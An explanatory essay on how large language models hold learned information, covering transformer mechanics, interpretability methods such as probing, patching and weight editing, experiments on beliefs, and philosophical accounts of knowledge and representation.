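# What it means for a neural network to know something, and in what form it holds what it has learned

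## What a trained network contains

When people say that a large language model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they usually mean that it gives the right answer when asked where the tower is. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next. It is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each output it takes from the layer before by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The file that holds the model consists almost entirely of these weights, which makes it puzzling to say that the model knows where the tower is. No line in the file reads "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and nothing in it looks like an entry for the tower that a reader could find, check and delete.

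OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such files that anyone may download. The larger model has 116.83 billion weights and takes up 60.8 gibibytes. About one percent of the weights form two tables with a row of numbers for each of the 201,088 text fragments in the model's vocabulary, so a person can tell which row belongs to which fragment. The rest fill matrices whose rows and columns have no labels. OpenAI rounded most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, which is less information than it takes to pick out one letter of the alphabet. If the file contains a fact about Paris, the fact is stored in some pattern across many weights.

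### How training sets the weights

Nobody types those numbers in. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program takes a passage of text, feeds the network the beginning, and has it compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The program then compares the result with the token that really comes next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real token: if the passage continues with "Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Calculus supplies, for each weight, the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight alone went up a little. The program moves each weight a small step against its slope:

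new weight = old weight − step size × slope

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) briefly describes the training phase that practitioners call pre-training. For gpt-oss-120b, this phase covered trillions of tokens and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The training procedure doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. A network learns about it from the training texts, because giving "Paris" more probability in the right places lowers its error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what goes on in these networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A single training step typically changes a great many weights, and later steps, on passages about tax law or football, change many of the same weights again, so training leaves no record of which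 sentences shaped a given weight.

A second phase, called fine-tuning or post-training, makes the same kind of small adjustments for other purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a common version, in which people rate several answers to the same prompt and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more probable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems in coding, mathematics and science.

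The weights stay fixed after training, whatever the input, so each new conversation starts with no trace of earlier ones. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, change with each input. A copy of the model sitting unused on a disk contains weights but no activations. If the model still knows where the tower is in that state, this must be due to the weights.

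### The Eiffel Tower prompt, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token of the prompt has its own vector (a list of numbers) that the layers update in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this vector the residual stream. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" through Ministral-3-8B, an open transformer model from the French company Mistral AI. This trace provides a real example of the steps.

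The tokenizer first splits the prompt into eleven tokens: The, E, iff, el, Tower, is, located, in, the, city, of. The tower's name takes up four tokens, so no single token stands for the tower.

The next step is embedding, in which the model looks up each token's row in the first of the two vocabulary tables and uses it as the starting value of that token's residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b, each row has 2,880 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "of" is the same in any text.

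A transformer with no layers between the tables can still make predictions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it would have to predict the next token from "of" alone. Everything that makes "Paris" a better guess than "the" or "course" has to come from the layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. At every position it computes a set of proportions over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to blend information from those residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. (It does this several times in parallel, in units known as attention heads.) The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, then processes each token's vector by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple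 non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole layer as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's residual stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are what that layer's attention and MLP add to it. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

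The stream at "of" starts with no information about the tower, and MLP layers cannot read from other positions, so any information about the tower must reach "of" through attention. People who study factual recall have long disputed where the network links the tower to the city. The MLP layers are an obvious candidate, if only because of their size. In gpt-oss-120b they hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion weights, though the model uses only 5.13 billion weights for any one token, because each MLP layer consists of 128 alternative blocks and only four are used.

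The last step is unembedding. The model takes the final vector at the last position, here "of", and multiplies it with each row of the second vocabulary table, which yields one score per token. An exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(Paris) = exp(score of Paris) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The program picks a high-probability token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again to get the next one. It bases this choice only on the output at the last position, because only that position can draw on the entire prompt.

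He and colleagues also applied the unembedding step after each of the 34 layers, a technique called the logit lens. At "of", the early layers give what looks like nonsense ("Nobody", "dames", "Arias"). The top token is "city" from layer 19 to layer 24, then "Paris" from layer 25 to the output, except at one layer near the end. At the earlier word "in", "Paris" becomes the top token at layer 23. It is also the model's final prediction there, although this sentence continues with "the city of".

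*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such techniques to lay people, cautions that the lens shows what is present in an activation but not what the model uses; information that matters later may never appear as a top-ranked token. The output therefore doesn't establish that the model decides on the category first and then the name. The rubbish in the early layers may well reflect the lens more than the network, whose intermediate results don't have to be in a form that the last table can decode. The run does show that "Paris" comes out as the most probable next token after a long series of multiplications and additions, and that the program never fetches a sentence about the tower.

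### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

The prompt in this example contains "Eiffel Tower" but not "Paris", so the connection between them must come from the weights. A different case is the prompt "Ada moved to Turin last year. Ada lives in the city of", where Ada is nobody famous. A model will very likely continue with "Turin", but its weights don't need to contain anything about Ada. The prompt supplies the city, and the weights contain whatever lets the model reuse a name from earlier in the text.

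Researchers call what comes from the weights "parametric knowledge", because weights are also called parameters. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes it as knowledge acquired in training and embedded in the model's weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) defines it more behaviourally, as a subject, a relation and whatever the model produces for the third term, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". By that definition, parametric knowledge can be false, although the word "knowledge" normally implies truth.

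What a network has learned can also go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the football World Cup. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model that finished training before then will still tend to name Argentina unless the prompt includes the new result.

When the two sources disagree, the outcome depends on many things. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Adding "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the prompt should change nothing, since it is true, but GPT-2 then produces "Chicago". The larger LLaMA-7B did the same only after the added sentence was repeated many times. Both models are small and old, and a current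 one is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Newer models, however, readily follow a prompt that plainly contradicts what they have learned. In a single-author study, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions and stated a false answer just before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Four of the five models did so at least 94% of the time even on the most popular items, so the obscurity of the questions does not explain the result. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false one, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85% and 84%. When the prompt asked the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

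A wrong answer after a misleading prompt does not show that the right one is missing from the weights. Fouilhé and colleagues ran 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and also asked the questions without the false statement to check whether the models could answer them. All but the smallest models did well on capitals in this check, so for them the memorised answer does compete with the prompt. When asked who wrote a given book, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models scored zero even without the false statement, so their apparent deference to the prompt only reflects that they don't know the answer. Larger models tended to stick to the memorised answer more often. But with the same weights and the same false statement, rephrasing the question could shift the share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more in the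 most extreme case. To say definitively whether a model knows a fact, one therefore has to decide which phrasing counts.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model's answers to questions are one kind of evidence about what it knows. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, unlike with a human subject, researchers also have complete access to every number inside the model. They use this access in two main ways.

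A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. For example, to build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the residual stream activations at some layer for each, and trains the classifier to predict from those activations alone whether the statement was true.

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to activations or weights to see how the output changes. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to an average value, or deletes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Meng and colleagues' version, the model first processes a sentence about the Space Needle whose completion is "Seattle". It then processes the sentence with random noise added to the tower's name, and finally with the same noise but one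 activation restored from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation mattered. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations as the model generates text, to influence the output in a chosen way. Changes to weights persist after the run. Meng and colleagues altered a weight matrix so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

### Two questions

The sentence about the Eiffel Tower raises two questions. Does the word "knows" require only reliably right answers, or something more like a belief? And if a network does know something, in what form does it hold that knowledge?

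There are five candidate accounts of what a network's knowledge is. The first treats it as an ability, so a network knows where the Eiffel Tower is if it can answer and act accordingly across enough situations, whatever happens inside it. The second places the knowledge in the weights taken together, each of which helps store many things at once. The third, the feature account, identifies it with directions in the space of possible activation vectors, such as a direction for being in France. The fourth holds that networks store facts one by one, in particular weights that link the tower to Paris much as a dictionary links a word to its definition. The fifth, the circuit account, holds that the knowledge is a procedure, carried out by a set of connected components, that starts from the tower's name and ends with "Paris".

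## Senses of "know": ability, disposition, belief and information

Someone who asks whether a network knows where the Eiffel Tower is may be asking whether it contains the information, whether it has a skill, whether it reliably answers and acts correctly on this fact, or whether it has a true belief that is more than a lucky guess. A network can know something in one of these senses but not in another, and some of the disagreement about what language models know comes from people using "know" in different senses.

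### What each sense demands

Containing information is the least demanding sense of "know". An object contains information about something if a suitably equipped person could learn about that thing by examining the object. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of dictionaries and animal tracks in the snow. We can learn from both, but the snow doesn't know which animals crossed it. A network contains a fact in this sense as soon as somebody has a method for extracting it. Even sceptics usually accept that trained models contain information in this way.

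Knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is the case, a distinction the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Most cyclists cannot state a rule for keeping their balance, and Ryle denied that they must be applying one without realizing it. He argued that if acting intelligently required first consulting a rule, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end. He also distinguished skill from habit. A habit repeats one performance, while a skilled person adjusts to new circumstances and learns from mistakes. A network with know-how in this sense has to perform well over a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training examples, but it doesn't need any internal state that is true or false.

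The ability account of knowledge can also cover single facts, if we treat knowing a fact as a stable disposition to answer and act correctly wherever that fact matters. A model that knows in this sense that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will answer correctly under many phrasings of the question, plan the right train journey, and notice the mistake in an itinerary that puts the tower in Rome.

Philosophers have usually required more for knowledge than true belief. On the traditional account, the belief must also be justified. Reliabilists instead require that it come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Both conditions are meant to rule out beliefs that are true by luck, which is hard to do. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example. John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal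 is a dog, but a real sheep is standing elsewhere in the field, where he can't see it. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep in the field.

A network could be in John's position if it answered "Paris" whenever someone asked for the location of a French landmark. It would be right about the Eiffel Tower and wrong about the papal palace in Avignon, and its correct answer would not depend on anything specific to the tower. Fierro and colleagues point to experiments that try to exclude such guesses by discarding any fact that a model gets right even when essential parts of the prompt are missing. They also list several candidates for justification, such as tracing an answer to training texts, having the model write out its reasoning, or checking that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, but nobody has settled which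 of these count.

The same paper turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on models. One of the strictest comes from Crispin Sartwell, who thinks that knowledge is simply true belief but sets a high standard for belief. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model fully believes a statement only if

- it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives,
- it believes everything that follows from the statement, and
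- it believes nothing that implies the statement is false.

No human could meet the second condition, since anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. A milder version, based on J. L. Austin, covers only relevant consequences. For example, a model that knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should perhaps also get his place of residence right. Most experiments on factual knowledge set a much lower standard. The usual test is whether a model correctly fills in the blank in a single sentence. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups favoured different definitions.

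### Knowledge that is held and knowledge that is active

Belief is a propositional attitude, a state directed at something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides such attitudes into dispositional and occurrent ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. An occurrent attitude is active at the time, as when someone looks at a medal table and judges that France has won more medals than Australia. For Chalmers, a neural network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations.

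This pairing sensibly implies that if an unused copy of a model on a disk knows anything, it knows it the way a sleeping person does. But it does not imply that the weights hold a separate belief for every question the model can answer. A model that can multiply will answer that 17 times 24 is 408, even if that product never appeared in its training data. In that case its weights hold a method for working out the answer, and the judgement exists only once the model has run. Similarly, most readers would have agreed a minute ago that the Eiffel Tower is taller than a giraffe, but few had ever formed that belief.

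### Four test cases

A thermostat contains information about the temperature of a room, because some part of it changes with the temperature. It also has an ability of a sort, since it keeps the room at 70 degrees in ordinary weather, though it never learns and has only one response. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He calls these "generalized" propositional attitudes because a thermostat may not have attitudes in the ordinary sense. The broader category lets researchers describe machines without first deciding whether machines have minds. But if "know" became equally broad, it would hardly be worth disputing that a language model knows where the tower is.

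In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a **giant lookup table**, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the one so far and types out the next line. The table couldn't be built, since it would need more entries than the universe has particles, but by construction it would respond as well as an intelligent person, and so would have any disposition to answer that knowledge might require. Block nevertheless concluded that it has no intelligence, and that its answers show only the intelligence of the programmers who filled the table. Agreeing with him means accepting that knowledge depends partly on how a system produces its answers, because if the right dispositions were enough, the table would know.

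Language models are not tables of this kind. The 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary can form about 10^53 different ten-token prompts, and the model has about 10^11 weights. Even if only a tiny fraction of those prompts make sense, the model cannot have an entry for each and must compute its answers from something more compact. It may still contain a much smaller list of facts.

A Go program such as AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, knows how to play. It cannot state that a group of stones with two separate internal spaces is safe from capture, which beginners learn in their first lesson, but its moves are consistent with this principle. Ryle would not have counted that inability against its skill. It is less clear whether the program knows the principle as a fact, because it has only half of the disposition: it acts correctly but cannot answer. We could write propositions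 that match its play, but many would take the form "in positions like this one, play here", and it isn't clear what we would gain by calling those beliefs. The program's estimate of its chance of winning from a given position is a better candidate for a belief, because the estimate can be wrong and the program uses it to choose moves.

The last case is a **model that gives the right answer under only one phrasing**. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Its weights contain the information, and it passes the fill-in-the-blank protocol if the researcher picks the first sentence. But it lacks the stable disposition to answer correctly, and it doesn't count as knowing on any account that requires beliefs to agree with each other. Perhaps it partly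 knows, like someone who can enter a door code on the keypad but can't recite it. Dispositions come in degrees, so a report on what a model knows could give the share of phrasings and tasks on which it succeeds.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Some people think these distinctions are irrelevant because a language model is not the kind of thing that can know anything. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, gives the best-known statement of this view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). His argument begins with the "bare-bones" model, meaning the trained network without the chat program around it.

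1. A bare-bones model does one thing: given some text, it computes which words are likely to come next.
2. Which words are likely depends on how people write, whether or not what they write is true. "Neil Armstrong" follows "The first person to walk on the Moon was" in the same way that "the Shire" follows a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to.
3. The mechanisms inside the model therefore cannot be sensitive to truth.
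4. Only something with a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood has beliefs in the full sense, and knowledge requires belief.
5. So a bare-bones model knows nothing, although it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

Shanahan adds that it is a category mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For comparison, he notes that one can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*.

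The weak point is the step from 2 to 3. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a goal does not determine the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory, an ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and added up. The agent cares only about value, but it needs good probabilities to choose well. Similarly, tracking the truth may be a good means of predicting text. The best continuation of a new multiplication problem is usually the correct product. To predict posts on a conspiracy theory forum, it helps to track what is true as well as what the members believe.

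This reply gives some reason to expect next-token training to produce truth-tracking, but it shows only that the two are compatible. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that beliefs are not inevitable, because theorists have modelled situations in which an organism does better by ignoring its surroundings than by learning about them. They conclude that the question is largely empirical. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that engineers train the models on next-token prediction. He objects only to the word "just", because the description gives too little detail to answer ordinary questions about why a model produced a particular output.

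In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make a different argument, that a system trained only on form (strings of characters or words) has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and the training text supplies only the form. If knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda involves grasping what the sentence means, such a system cannot know it. The investor example doesn't address this argument, because the investor's beliefs are about companies from the start. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that a sceptic could say a model's internal states are not the sort of thing that can be true or false. Whether that is right depends on what it takes for an internal state to represent something. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, and many current models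 have also learned from images, people's ratings and running code. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat the lack of contact with the world and the training objective as separate challenges to the idea that language models represent the world.

Hofweber and colleagues offer the sceptic a further argument. They grant that models have internal states that represent the world, and even that these states form a world model. But they say that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an act of imagination isn't. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state that improves the predictions fulfils its function even if it is false, so they conclude that it isn't a belief. They think fine-tuning can change this, because when human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs.

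There are two difficulties with this. First, natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving offspring, and false beliefs sometimes help with that, yet few people conclude that reproductive success is the only standard for human beliefs. Second, raters reward what looks true to them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, of the kind OpenAI used for gpt-oss, rewards a model more directly for being right, but only on subjects where a program can check the answers.

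In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he never meant to say what models are in some deep metaphysical sense. He thinks the word was originally used for situations in which someone finds something out, for example by looking to see whether a pot is full of water, and then behaves differently. A simple chatbot can't do this. The word needs fewer caveats as one adds vision, web search, the ability to run code and finally a body. This view is much milder than "it only predicts the next token", and it gives more reason to apply the word to present systems than to those of 2022, since a model that can search the web or run a program can check some of its answers against something outside itself.

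### Belief as whatever best explains the behaviour

According to interpretivism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good enough sense of what it does. Chalmers traces the programme to the 1970s. David Lewis imagined being given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out from those alone what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson set the same task but allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. The difference matters for Block's table because only Lewis's interpreter could look inside the machine. Daniel Dennett's version is the most familiar in discussions of AI. He used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent.

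Predictability is not enough to show that a system has beliefs, since we can predict what a stone will do without mentioning beliefs. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in a blog post that one can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. The interpreter must therefore assume a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together, and then check whether the system comes close to it.

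Dispositionalism, which Eric Schwitzgebel defends, is closely related to interpretivism. It holds that to believe something is to have most of the dispositions people associate with that belief, such as saying certain things, drawing certain conclusions and feeling surprise if it turns out to be false. An interpretivist asks which whole set of beliefs and desires best fits the behaviour, while a dispositionalist can check one belief at a time. For language models, Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", that leaves out the dispositions to have experiences. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes its behavioural condition, which is that the model, when asked directly about P, "consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content consistent with P".

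Ward and colleagues tested for a slightly stronger property by asking models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, along with many similar triples. A model that answered yes to the first two questions counted as coherent if it also answered yes to the third. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were often coherent, but size and fine-tuning made no clear difference. A program that answered yes to everything would be perfectly coherent, so the coherence score means little without the accuracy scores that Ward and colleagues also report. The test also covers only question-answering, and interpretivists care at least as much about what a system does.

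### Predicting a model from a single number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretivist idea into an experiment. They gave a model a case with an unknown yes-or-no answer, then posed many different questions and decisions to the model. If the model acts as if it holds a belief about the case, a single number should predict all of its responses.

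They used three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a given player is one. In the third, the model reads about two versions of a social science experiment and must judge which produced the higher average result.

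Each domain had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. One prompt asks for a numerical probability, and two more ask for a rating or a range. The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these is plain: should this patient be screened? The remaining twelve state the stakes in three equivalent ways, at four levels each. For example, the prompt may tell the model

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%,
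- that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one, or
- that a bet pays nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

An agent that cares only about the expected result should say yes in all three cases if it thinks the probability is above 10%, and no if it thinks the probability is lower.

The statistical model assigns each case a latent belief *z* between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt *j*, it assumes that

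logit Pr(yes to prompt *j*) = α(j) + β(j) × logit(*z*), with β(j) > 0

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The condition on β means that a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. The two constants belong to the prompt and stay the same for all cases. Together they fix a threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and β fixes how sharply the model switches there. With a threshold of 10% and β = 1, a model with *z* = 0.05 says yes 32% of the time, and one with *z* = 0.3 says yes 79% of the time. With β = 5, the figures are about 2% and 99.9%. The stated probabilities should scatter around *z* itself, which is what entitles Smolin and Wilder to read *z* as a degree of belief and not just as some number that happens to fit.

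They fitted these constants on some of the cases, separately for each of nine models. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and by R², which is the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions account for. Scores broadly rose with general capability. The most capable models reached concordance values of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60% to 90%, while less capable ones did much worse. Using two numbers for *z*, or a more flexible curve in place of the formula, made no detectable difference.

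Smolin and Wilder also tried a harder test. They fitted the formula on two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted responses to the remaining one, or fitted it on two domains and predicted responses in the third. R² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the best models, but the predictions became much less accurate for weak models.

Stronger and weaker models also differed in their thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, mostly switched from no to yes near the probability that the prompt implied. Weaker models such as Google's Gemma 3 4B had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to say that weaker models have degrees of belief, since their responses vary with *z*, but they don't think it useful to say that these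 models hold them as probabilities and then apply the stated rule. For the best models, the other 15 prompts added little, since the answer to the simple request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance.

For an interpretivist, this is good evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least about one-off decisions with a yes-or-no unknown. It is weaker evidence on other views, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. A lookup table with the same responses would get the same scores. The prompts also tell the model to reason in writing before it answers, so its responses may agree partly because it writes out similar reasoning each time. The scores measure how well a model's responses fit together, not whether they are right, so a model that consistently overestimated the risk of kidney disease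 could still score very well.

The experiment also does not bear directly on knowledge of facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each prompt supplies either the patient's age and blood pressure history or the transcript of the game, and the model judges a case it has presumably never seen. In Chalmers's terms, this is closer to an occurrent judgement than to a dispositional belief.

### Which thing has the belief

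In "The model believes that Jamie is the werewolf", "the model" could refer to the weights, which thousands of users may share, or to the weights together with one conversation. It could also refer to a persona, the character a model plays after a prompt tells it to be, say, a cautious doctor. Ward and colleagues adopt Shanahan's idea of language models as role-players and attribute beliefs to such characters.

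Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on the first two options. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases per domain. Each model reasoned about each case in five separate runs without committing to a number, then continued each of the five texts five times, giving a probability each time. This produced 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case was due to which piece of reasoning it was continuing. In a related test, responses from one line of reasoning helped to predict responses from another on the same case, but responses from the same line usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin.

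A model can hold different beliefs about the same patient in two conversations, even though its weights are the same in both. This complicates Chalmers's pairing. If a user mentions early in a conversation that Ada has moved to Turin, the model is disposed to say "Turin" for the rest of that conversation, even while it is computing nothing. That disposition depends on the weights and the stored conversation together. It is not in the weights alone, which are the same for every user, and it is not an active judgement.

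Personas make it harder to say what a model believes. Wilder asks whether a model that gives incompatible answers in different roles is a platform running several agents, each with its own beliefs, or a single agent with beliefs underneath the roles. On the platform view, the answers contradict each other no more than the lines of two characters in a play do. On the single-agent view, they may show that the agent is incoherent or has no real beliefs. A model prompted to play a flat-earther will give the standard answer about the Earth's shape in the next conversation, with the same weights. It seems reasonable here to attribute the knowledge to the weights and the false statements to the role, because the right answer returns whenever the role is absent. In the case of the kidney patient, the model may have no such default, only judgements that differ from one conversation to another.

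## When an internal state represents something

Beliefs are true or false, so a network can have beliefs only if something inside it can be true or false. Its activations are numbers, and a number like 0.37 has to stand for something before it can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about what makes an activation stand for something.

### Why correlation is too cheap

A state must do more than correlate with something to represent it, because almost everything correlates with something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. The tree has no process that counts the rings and adjusts its growth to the total, so they don't represent its age to the tree. If a drought year leaves no ring, a forester may get the age wrong, but the missing ring doesn't cause the tree to malfunction.

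The usual measure of this kind of information is mutual information. It compares the uncertainty (entropy, written H) about a property Z before and after one learns the state h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If Z has two equally likely values and its value can always be determined from the state, the mutual information between them is one bit. If the state and Z are independent, it is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so smoke and fire carry equal information about each other, whereas a map represents a city and the city doesn't represent the map. Something can also carry information about things it doesn't represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where it was printed.

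Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". In that sense, networks have representations by definition, whether or not they have beliefs.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, looked for stricter conditions that researchers could test. Take a system S, such as a language model, and a task D, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Let Z be a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject. For each input s, the system computes a vector of activations h(s) at some point inside it, and h(D) is the pattern of these vectors over the whole task. The pattern h(D) represents Z if it meets three criteria:

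- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** S uses that information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

Harding regards these as components shared by many theories of representation, and pairs each with an experiment. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe on some inputs and checks whether it predicts Z accurately on others.

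To test whether the model uses Z, the researcher alters h(s) so that plausible probes can no longer read Z from it, leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model gets worse specifically at predictions that depend on Z. Suppose a model prefers "is" to "are" after "the man with the children", by 99% to 1%. If the alteration changes this to 50% each, the model was using whether the subject was singular or plural. If the model instead switches to "was", the alteration has probably disturbed something else.

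The test for misrepresentation is to correct a suspected error in the activations and see whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects that its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. If the model instead had no representation of parts of speech, its activations would carry no information about them.

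No experiment can fully satisfy these conditions, because the requirement to leave the vector "otherwise unchanged" covers an unlimited number of other properties, and researchers can check only some of them. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

### Yetman's alternative

Yetman keeps the information criterion, divides use into more specific conditions and drops misrepresentation. On his account, an internal state R of a system S represents something, z, if

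- R carries information about z,
- S is able to exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways that relate to z, and
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman says these conditions are jointly sufficient, but takes no position on whether they are all necessary. "Robustly" means that small changes in the circumstances wouldn't disrupt the behaviour. Someone who navigates by a map of Toronto exploits its information about streets but not its information about ink, and someone who uses the map to soak up spilled milk doesn't exploit the information about streets either. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to one task, because having a map should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

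Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, because he rejects the reason for it, which is that correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. A driver who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will consistently get lost. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if he stays on them. The effect of a representation depends on the procedure that uses it, so Yetman concludes that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. He also points out that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false.

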